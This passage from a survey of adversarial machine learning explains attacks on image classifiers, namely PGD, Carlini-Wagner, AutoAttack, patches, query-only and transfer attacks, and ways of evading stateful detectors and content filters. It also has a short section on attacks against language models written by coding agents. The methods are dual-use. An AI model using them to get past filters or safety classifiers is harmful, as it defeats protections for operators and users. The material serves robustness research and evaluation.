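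A search that takes small steps can still get stuck. In the two-input example, a search that begins at (0.3, 0.5) moves to (0.4, 0.6) and stays there, because b has reached its limit and the slope for a is zero. The score at that point is 0.2, so the search fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore ran the iterated attack repeatedly from random points within the budget. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. "Projection" means returning to the nearest permitted point, which is the same as clipping when the budget is L-infinity.

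Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet their losses were nearly equal, and no run did much better than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks. Their adversarially trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

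PGD remained sensitive to the step size, which the user has to choose. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) got better results on both datasets by choosing the step size at random, with no extra computation. Other variants add momentum or transform the image before computing each gradient, mainly to help the perturbation transfer.

### DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack

*DeepFool*, which appeared in 2015, before the iterated methods, went back to the minimum-distance problem. It aimed at perturbations as small as those of the L-BFGS attack in much less time. For a classifier with two classes and score s, each step is

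r = −s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖² × ∇s(x)

If the score were linear, this step would follow the shortest path to the boundary, at right angles to it. Because the score is curved, the step lands slightly off the boundary, so the algorithm recomputes the gradient and steps again until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the change by 2% to push the image over the boundary. On the two-input classifier, the first step goes to about (0.541, 0.435), where the score is 0.05. The second goes to (0.564, 0.422), where the score is just below zero. The total change has an L2 length of 0.166, compared with 0.2 for the first successful point in the table.

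When there are many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap in scores by the length of that gap's gradient, then steps towards the nearest class. On the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack, and it took 1.1 seconds where L-BFGS took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its average perturbation was 0.19%, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The GoogLeNet comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because the test measured L2 length and the fast gradient sign method was built for the L-infinity norm.

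Unlike DeepFool, which accepts any wrong label, Carlini and Wagner wanted a targeted attack that would be as reliable as the L-BFGS attack and find smaller perturbations. They kept the L-BFGS attack's penalty structure but tested seven penalties, the worst of which produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was among the worst. Near a clean image, the probability of the target class hardly responds to small changes, so cross-entropy needs an enormous weight to move the search at all. As the image approaches the boundary, the gradient grows by a factor of several hundred thousand, and the same weight makes the search move too fast to limit distortion.

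Their preferred penalty uses the raw scores Z, before the network converts them into probabilities. For a target class t, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × max(Zₘ − Zₜ, −κ)

where Zₘ is the highest score among the other classes. Suppose κ is zero. If the target has a score of 2 and its best rival has 5, the penalty is 3, and it falls steadily as the gap closes. Once the target leads, the penalty is zero and the search works only on shrinking the perturbation. Setting κ to a positive number demands a lead of that size, which produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A binary search finds a suitable c.

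Carlini and Wagner also changed how the attack keeps pixels within range. They wrote each altered pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w. This avoids clipping, which can interfere with solvers that carry over momentum from earlier steps. They also made sure that every reported success survived rounding to whole brightness levels. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which can undo changes this small.

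They compared targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, with a random wrong label as the target. Each attack could use whatever budget it needed. The success rates and the average L-infinity size of the successful perturbations were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Iterated fast gradient | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.010) |
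| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity version | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

Most of the improvement over the one-step attack came from iterating. On these undefended networks, the more elaborate method added little in the L-infinity norm. The gain was larger in L2, where the average perturbation length for untargeted attacks on ImageNet was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. For these two norms, the new attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

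### The defeat of defensive distillation

The choice of penalty mattered far more when the network had a defence. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had proposed a method that seemed to stop attacks almost completely. They first train a network whose raw scores are divided by a constant T, the temperature, before they become probabilities. They then train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing the scores by T. In use, the second network runs without the division. Distillation cut the success rate of an attack that changes a few influential pixels at a time from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

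Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation could reduce the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and took this to mean that the network had become smoother and less sensitive. Carlini and Wagner showed that the gradients had vanished because the network's raw scores had grown. During training, the scores become T times larger, which offsets the division by T. At T = 100, their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. When the division is removed after training, these larger scores produce extreme probabilities, which make the gradients vanish.

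If a two-class network scores the correct class 2 higher than the wrong one, the probability of the wrong class is about 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't move the boundary between the classes, but it increases the lead to 200 and reduces that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to this probability, so it is also zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow.

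The Carlini-Wagner penalty avoids the problem because it uses the raw scores. The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images from both datasets in all three norms that Carlini and Wagner tested. The average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but the latter is still less than three brightness steps per value if spread evenly. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5% in the original MNIST tests, but it had no effect on the distance the new attack needed.

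Even the L-BFGS attack worked again on the distilled network once Carlini and Wagner gave it the new penalty or divided the scores by T before computing the loss. The same division did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why. They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, by computing high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and passing them to the distilled one.

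### AutoAttack

Many later defences failed in similar ways, often because their designers had tested them with a poorly tuned PGD. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) set out to build a test that needs no tuning. They found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running it for longer makes a test seem more thorough than it is. They also found that PGD ignores whether the search is making progress.

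Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and reviews it at set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The large early steps explore the permitted region before smaller ones refine the result.

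They also replaced the cross-entropy, for the reason that had undone defensive distillation. One CIFAR-10 defence produced such large scores that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and simply dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again. The Carlini-Wagner penalty avoids zero gradients, but its value still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio, does not:

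−(z_y − z_m) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_m is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the top three scores are 10, 4 and 1 and the 10 belongs to the correct class, the loss is −6/9, or about −0.67, and it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100.

Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy and 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss. With the new loss, the figures fell to 50.47% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore strengthened the attack more than the new step-size rule did.

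AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with each loss, using a targeted form of the new loss that tries nine wrong classes. It also runs two other kinds of attack, FAB and Square Attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, a minimum-distance attack that builds on DeepFool by adding random restarts and a step back towards the original image. Square Attack uses random changes and the network's scores instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

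Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy, while the version with the new loss reduced it to zero. This casts some doubt on the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, since both versions use only gradients, though their evidence came from networks without such numerical problems. Accuracy on their own networks fell only slightly under AutoAttack, from 89.6% to 88.5% on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, and from 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10, at 8/255.

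Another CIFAR-10 network shows why the ensemble includes different kinds of attack. FAB had no effect on it, the better of the two Auto-PGD runs left 32.3% accuracy, and Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, left 20.4%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats this kind of pattern as a warning sign. White-box attacks should normally beat attacks that use only the network's outputs, and more attack steps should lower accuracy. If an experiment contradicts either expectation, the gradients are probably unreliable.

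Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard but notes that some later single attacks can outperform it. One of them, LAFEAT, uses the outputs of the network's hidden layers as well as its final scores. The same paper discusses losses that reduce floating-point error in the cross-entropy gradient, so rounding was still causing researchers to overestimate robustness nine years after Carlini and Wagner's paper.

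### Universal perturbations and patches

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network on most inputs. Such a pattern is easy to find for a linear classifier with two classes, because the best perturbation depends only on the weights and is the same for every member of a class. For a deep network, finding one requires a search over many inputs.

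*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual algorithm, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2017. The algorithm starts with an empty pattern v and takes each training input x in turn. If the network gives x + v the same label as x, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that changes the label, and the program adds it to v. If v exceeds the size limit, the program shrinks it to fit. The program goes through the inputs repeatedly until the pattern fools the network on the desired share of them or the program reaches a fixed number of passes. Later additions can undo earlier successes, so the program has to measure the success rate again after each pass.

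Ma and colleagues attacked networks that identify radio transmitters by tiny flaws in their hardware, using signals from ten devices. With full access to one such network, the fast gradient sign method made it misidentify 87.2% of transmissions, and PGD 96.2%. Both methods need the signal before they can compute the perturbation, which is a serious obstacle when the signal is already being transmitted. A universal perturbation can be computed beforehand, and theirs still caused errors on 81.7% of transmissions in a test that combined several practical difficulties, including an unfamiliar victim model. However, they added it to the processed signal in software, so it never passed through a real radio channel. A compromised relay that must forward messages immediately has the same timing problem, so universal perturbations are a natural choice for it.

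An adversarial patch is limited in area rather than in how much each pixel may change. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. Its 7,500 values can take any brightness, so the change can have an L2 length of up to 87, about seven times that of a perturbation that changes every value in the image by the full 8/255. The patch is small only in area, and a person can see it easily.

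Brown and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. As *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) summarises it, a function A(p, x, l, t) pastes the patch p into the image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or change of size. The attacker looks for the patch that maximises

E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

where E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. In each round, the program pastes the patch into randomly chosen scenes and computes the gradient for the patch's own pixels. It then changes those pixels to make the target label more probable. The averaging comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), whose method, expectation over transformation, produces perturbations that keep working when the viewpoint changes. Croce and Hein used the same idea against defences that add randomness to the network, averaging 20 gradients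 for each step. A finished patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen, which is why most physical attacks use patches or something like them.

### Text and attacks written by AI agents

Text can't be changed in small steps, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies between two others the way a brightness of 0.41 lies between 0.40 and 0.42. The attacker can still compute a gradient by representing each token as a list of numbers, with a one for the token in use and zeros for all the others. The gradient then estimates how much the loss would change if another token replaced it. But replacing a token is a large change, so the estimate is often wrong, for the same reason that the fast gradient sign method failed on the curved boundary. Trying every combination is impossible, since 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 3 ×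 10⁷⁰ of them. The standard methods therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, run the model on each, and keep the best.

Text also interrupts the gradient within a chain of models. If an encoder passes numbers to a language model, an attacker with both sets of weights can compute the gradient through the whole chain and run unmodified PGD on the image. But if the first model passes on text, the gradient stops where that model picks its words. The attacker then has to search, or aim for a particular text from the first model and hope that the second reacts as intended.

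AI agents have begun to write attack algorithms of this kind. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received more than 30 published attacks on language models and their results, then repeatedly wrote and tested new algorithms within a fixed computing budget. One test was to find an input that makes a model output a random string of tokens. The best algorithm reached a tenth of the loss of the best published methods, even after an automatic search had tuned those methods' settings. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing ideas, and new ideas were rare. An agent that started with only one published attack reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 for the same agent with the full set.

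Agents have been less successful at breaking individual defences for image classifiers. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark of 75 such defences, on which the best agents broke 75% of those written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research.

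## Attacks tested with nothing but queries

A query attack searches for a perturbation using only the victim model's replies, so it can work against commercial models whose weights are private. Text passed between two models obstructs gradient-based attacks but not query attacks, which treat the whole system as one function from input to output. Most published tests, however, have been on a single image classifier.

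Researchers usually run the victim model on their own computers, let the attack program see only the model's outputs, and count the queries. The count estimates how many queries an outsider would need, but it doesn't account for the price of a query, the provider's rate limits or the chance that someone notices the attack.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the replies include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences. The program raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two replies:

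slope for value i ≈ (L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is a change to value i alone. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per value. Inception v3 reads images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. Ten steps of projected gradient descent would need more than five million.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, a year before the fragile-features paper, nudged all the values at once in random directions:

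g = 1/(2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, n is the number of directions, and σ sets the size of the nudge. Each direction uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value. The bracket measures how much P rises along one direction, and the sum gives more weight to directions where P rises more.

The two-input classifier from the previous section had slopes of −2 and −0.5 at the original image. Its slope is −2.5 along the direction (1, 1) and −1.5 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (−2.5, −2.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which average to (−2, −0.5), the exact gradient. With two inputs, this doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the two directions cover the whole space. With an image, the attacker samples far fewer directions than there are values and accepts a poor estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries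 per estimate. In 268,203 dimensions, such an estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. The attack still works because the errors of successive estimates point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the useful parts add up.

They fed the estimates into projected gradient descent and ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 at an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attack had access to only the top class and its probability, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624.

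Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some of its labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and alternated between moving the image closer to a photograph of skiers and raising the "dog" score. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They showed only this example, and its perturbation budget was 0.1, twice that of the main tests.

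### Random search

An attacker with scores can also do without a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, described the method that later became part of AutoAttack. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering a colour by the full budget. Each round then has three steps:

1. The program picks a random square, at first about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image and smaller as the search goes on.
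2. For each colour, it sets every value in the square to the original plus the budget or the original minus the budget, choosing the sign at random.
3. It queries the network and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over its best rival has shrunk.

With a perturbation limit of 0.05, untargeted attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. The best earlier attack averaged 129 on ResNet-50. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images. Square changes work well because these networks scan images with small square filters. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339 queries.

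Averages like these cover only the successful attacks, so a weak attack can appear to need few queries. In the L2 tests on Inception v3, an attack called SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where every tested attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

The choice of loss also affects how many queries an attack needs. Tariolle and Yger (2026) found in *Opportunistic Target Selection* that attacks that only lower the correct class's probability waste queries by drifting between rival classes. Fixing the leading rival as the target early on cut the average number of iterations on ResNet-50 by up to 43%. This did not help attacks whose loss already measures the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, such as the standard Square Attack.

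### Walking along the boundary

A system that returns only a label gives the attacker much less information, since most small changes to the input leave the label the same. Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by testing 50 small random changes to an image and measuring how often the system still returned the target label. Their targeted attack worked on 90% of 100 images, but it needed a median of 2.7 million queries per image.

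Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reversed the usual order. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The program takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
2. It queries the network. Near a smooth boundary, about half of such steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the program shortens later steps, and otherwise it lengthens them.
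3. If the label is still wrong, it moves slightly towards the original and queries again.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, it keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back to the previous one.

On ResNet-50, the attack used about 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving. The final perturbations were smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack and slightly larger than DeepFool's. An attacker who only needs the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the image looked plainly like a cat to a person, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

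The method works with any test with a yes-or-no answer. Brendel and colleagues mention error rates in speech transcription, and an attacker could also test whether the last model in a chain has given a wrong answer. Because the attack needs no gradients, it also defeated defensive distillation. On two commercial recognition services from Clarifai, a few perturbations were as small as those in the laboratory, but most were far larger, between about 8 and 25 brightness steps per value.

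### Finding a direction from labels alone

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used rejected and accepted steps alike to estimate which way the boundary faces. At an image x on the boundary, the estimate is

v = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where the u_b are B random directions of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original one. Directions that lead to a wrong label count for the attacker, and the others count in reverse.

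The two-input classifier can show one iteration. The original image, a cat, is at (0.4, 0.4), and the attacker starts from a "dog" at (0.8, 0.5).

1. **Find the boundary.** A binary search on the line between the two images repeatedly queries the midpoint and keeps the half in which the label changes. It ends near (0.579, 0.445), at a distance of 0.184 from the original.
2. **Estimate the direction.** Suppose the program tries small steps right, left, up and down, where right raises the first value and up raises the second. Right and down give "dog", and left and up give "cat". The weighted average points right and down at 45 degrees, within about 5 degrees of the true direction.
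3. **Step away from the boundary.** The first step is as long as the current distance, 0.184, and leads to (0.709, 0.314). If the label there were "cat", the program would halve the step until it got "dog".
4. **Return to the boundary.** A new binary search towards the original ends near (0.534, 0.363), at a distance of 0.139.

This is almost the shortest possible distance. An attack on a real image takes many rounds, with 100 random directions in the first and more in later ones. Chen and colleagues also subtract the average of φ from each reply, which reduces the noise when the binary search stops slightly to one side of the boundary.

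These attacks start with an image the model already misclassifies, so "queries per success" has no clear meaning unless the experimenter sets a limit on the perturbation's size. Chen and colleagues therefore report the distance from the original image after a given number of queries. For untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet, their method reached a median L-infinity distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, compared with 0.262 and 0.234 for the Boundary Attack. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median of 0.219 after 5,000 queries.

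In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) instead fixed the distance and counted queries on ResNet-50. Their L2 threshold was 10, or about 6.6 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly.

| Attack | Median distance to reach | Median queries | Queries answered with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
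| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

RayS needs few queries because its search is narrower. It considers only perturbations that raise or lower every value by the same amount, flips the signs in one block at a time, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark paper, puts the early label-only attacks at around a million queries per image and the best of its time at under a thousand.

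The number of queries needed has kept falling. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that builds its starting pattern from the image's frequency statistics, which takes no queries, and then flips runs of neighbouring values that share a sign. With a limit of 3,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack made ResNet-50 misclassify all 200 test images, using an average of 180 queries and a median of 39. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, averaged 73 queries on the same type of network at the same perturbation budget. On four commercial image-labelling services, the new attack typically needed 10 to 20 queries.

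Some of the results reported for rival attacks look too weak. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images within 5,000 queries, but the distances in Chen and colleagues' paper imply a success rate above 50%. The comparison with ADBA, the strongest rival Liu and colleagues tested, is more informative. ADBA succeeded on 99% of images within 3,000 queries, using 236 on average.

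### The cost of queries and the risk of detection

Money and time were serious obstacles when these attacks needed millions of queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a Clarifai service. At that price, their label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per image, and their attack that uses scores about $28. An attack that takes 180 queries would cost about 43 cents. Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, so the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would have taken 11 hours.

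The stronger objection is that these attacks can be detected. Ordinary customers rarely send hundreds of nearly identical images, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such sequences instead of judging each image separately. *Blacklight* (2020) does this with compact fingerprints of past queries, and it often caught attacks after a handful of the thousands of queries they needed to succeed. Another method looks for a series of images whose top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, because label-only attacks spend most of their time near the decision boundary.

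These detectors can also flag innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which naturally look alike. Attackers can evade detection by adjusting the direction and size of their steps so that no two queries are similar enough to trigger the alarm, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), adaptive attacks of this kind raised the success rate against four detectors, including Blacklight, to almost 100%, from near zero for the best detector. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. The attacks' low query count probably doesn't fully explain this, since Blacklight often caught other attacks after a handful of queries.

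An attacker can also save queries by starting from a perturbation computed on a surrogate model, or by using the surrogate's gradient to choose which directions to try. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) includes a version of its attack that uses a surrogate's gradient in this way. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes several combined attacks, including BASES, which uses several surrogates and adjusts their weights based on the victim's outputs. Liu and colleagues warn that such attacks become much weaker when the surrogate and the victim have different architectures. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the query count also leaves out the computation needed to train a surrogate.

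Debenedetti and colleagues argue that attackers should minimise flagged queries rather than total queries. If a filter is meant to block pornography, a harmless-looking upload carries almost no risk for the attacker, but an upload that the filter flags may lead to the loss of the account. In their ImageNet tests, a query counts as flagged if the classifier gives it the original label. About half of HopSkipJump's queries and 84% of the Boundary Attack's were flagged.

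Their remedy is to replace the binary search. Suppose the program must locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between two images. A binary search takes about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. Starting at the unflagged end and moving one thousandth at a time may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A coarse search followed by a fine one takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

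With the one-flag search, RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries to reach a perturbation of 8/255, less than half as many as before, but two to three times as many queries overall. On a commercial detector of sexual images, the search also cut flagged queries by more than half, although the median perturbation was 32/255, four times as large. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to rounding, since a real service accepts only whole brightness levels and most label-only attacks rely on finer differences.

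The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump, where flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 and unflagged ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises such attacks for ignoring the number of unflagged queries, and proposes attacks that can be tuned to any relative weighting of the two kinds of query. Similarity detectors are also designed to catch a long series of tiny steps along one line, so an attacker facing both a content filter and a similarity detector cannot simply trade flagged queries for unflagged ones.

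## Transfer experiments between known models

A query attack starts a new search for every image, and the victim model's owner may notice the queries. A transfer attack runs the search on a surrogate model instead. To measure transfer, researchers choose both models, compute perturbations on one and count how many fool the other. They can also examine both models to study why perturbations transfer. The success rates are less reliable for predicting attacks on secret models, because the two models in such an experiment have usually learned the same classes from the same dataset.

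### Training a surrogate from the victim's answers

An attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), did so using only the labels that a victim model returned. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker collects a few typical inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and chooses a type of network that suits the task.
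2. The attacker queries the victim for the label of each input.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on these labelled inputs.
4. For each input, the program makes a new one by changing every pixel value by 0.1, in the direction that raises the surrogate's output for the label the victim gave. The new inputs join the old ones, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The new inputs lie in directions in which the surrogate's output changes, and the victim's labels for them help locate the victim's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying with random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from it.

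They then ran the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate. A deep network hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the resulting digits, although the surrogate itself classified only 81.2% of clean digits correctly. When the starting set was 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67%, but the hosted network still mislabelled 78.72% of its adversarial digits. Logistic regression surrogates are much simpler, and 800 queries were enough to train them and attack 10,000 images. A model hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96.19% of the adversarial images made with these surrogates, and one hosted by Google mislabelled 88.94%.

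These rates are now of historical interest. Papernot and colleagues created all three victims by uploading the MNIST digits to the companies' training services, so they did not attack a working product. The perturbation budget was 0.3, or about 76 brightness steps. Amazon's model, like the surrogate, was a form of logistic regression, which probably helped the adversarial examples transfer. The three victims also mislabelled 5% to 8% of clean digits.

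### Targeted attacks with one surrogate and with several

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer between three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all ImageNet networks. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value. Perturbations of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness steps always fooled the surrogate but fooled the other networks on at most 16% of images. Perturbations of about 23 steps fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of images.

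Targeted attacks rarely transferred. At a distortion of about 23 steps, the surrogate gave the chosen label for every image, while the other networks gave it for 0% to 4% of images. Raising the distortion to about 31 steps made little difference.

Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once and tested the result on the fifth. Their attack solves

minimise −ln(¼P₁ + ¼P₂ + ¼P₃ + ¼P₄)

where P₁ to P₄ are the probabilities that the four surrogates give to the chosen label. The fifth network now gave that label for 11% of images when it was GoogLeNet and for 46% when it was ResNet-50. These perturbations averaged about 30 steps, which is very large. Under an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the root mean square change cannot exceed 16.

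They also sent images to Clarifai's commercial service, which uses its own set of labels. They judged the returned label to be close to the chosen one for 18% of the images made with four surrogates and 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

The most thorough comparison is the February 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, who ran more than a hundred published attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and, in most tests, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Iterative untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255 each. The table gives the success rates of eight attacks, in per cent. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other three networks are convolutional, like the surrogate.

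| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step fast gradient sign | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Plain iteration | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 27.5 |
| Variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 31.9 |
| Gradient relevance | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 | 46.3 |
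| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 90.6 |

The plain iterative attack fools the surrogate almost every time, but of the eight attacks it is the worst against every other network. The one-step attack fools the surrogate only half the time but transfers better. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting. Just as a network trained too long on too few examples learns their peculiarities, an attack that closely follows one surrogate's gradient exploits peculiarities that other networks don't share.

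Part of the gap may be due to perturbation size. The one-step attack moves almost every pixel value by the full 16 brightness levels. In the plain iterative attack, a value that goes up six times and down four times ends only 3.2 levels from where it started. The lowest rates may also overstate transfer, since they include any images the victim model would mislabel anyway.

### Momentum, variance tuning and transformed images

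The momentum attack keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

gₖ₊₁ = μ × gₖ + ∇L(xₖ, y) / ‖∇L(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(gₖ₊₁))

Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and dividing by it stops one steep gradient from dominating the total. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. Plain iteration raises the value twice, lowers it and raises it again. The running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the momentum attack raises it every time. Momentum increases the success rate on ViT from 7.5% to 14.5%.

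Variance tuning also takes account of the gradients at nearby images. It computes

V(x) = (average gradient over random images near x) − ∇L(x, y)

and adds V(xₖ) to the gradient before the momentum step:

gₖ₊₁ = μ × gₖ + (∇L(xₖ, y) + V(xₖ)) / ‖∇L(xₖ, y) + V(xₖ)‖₁

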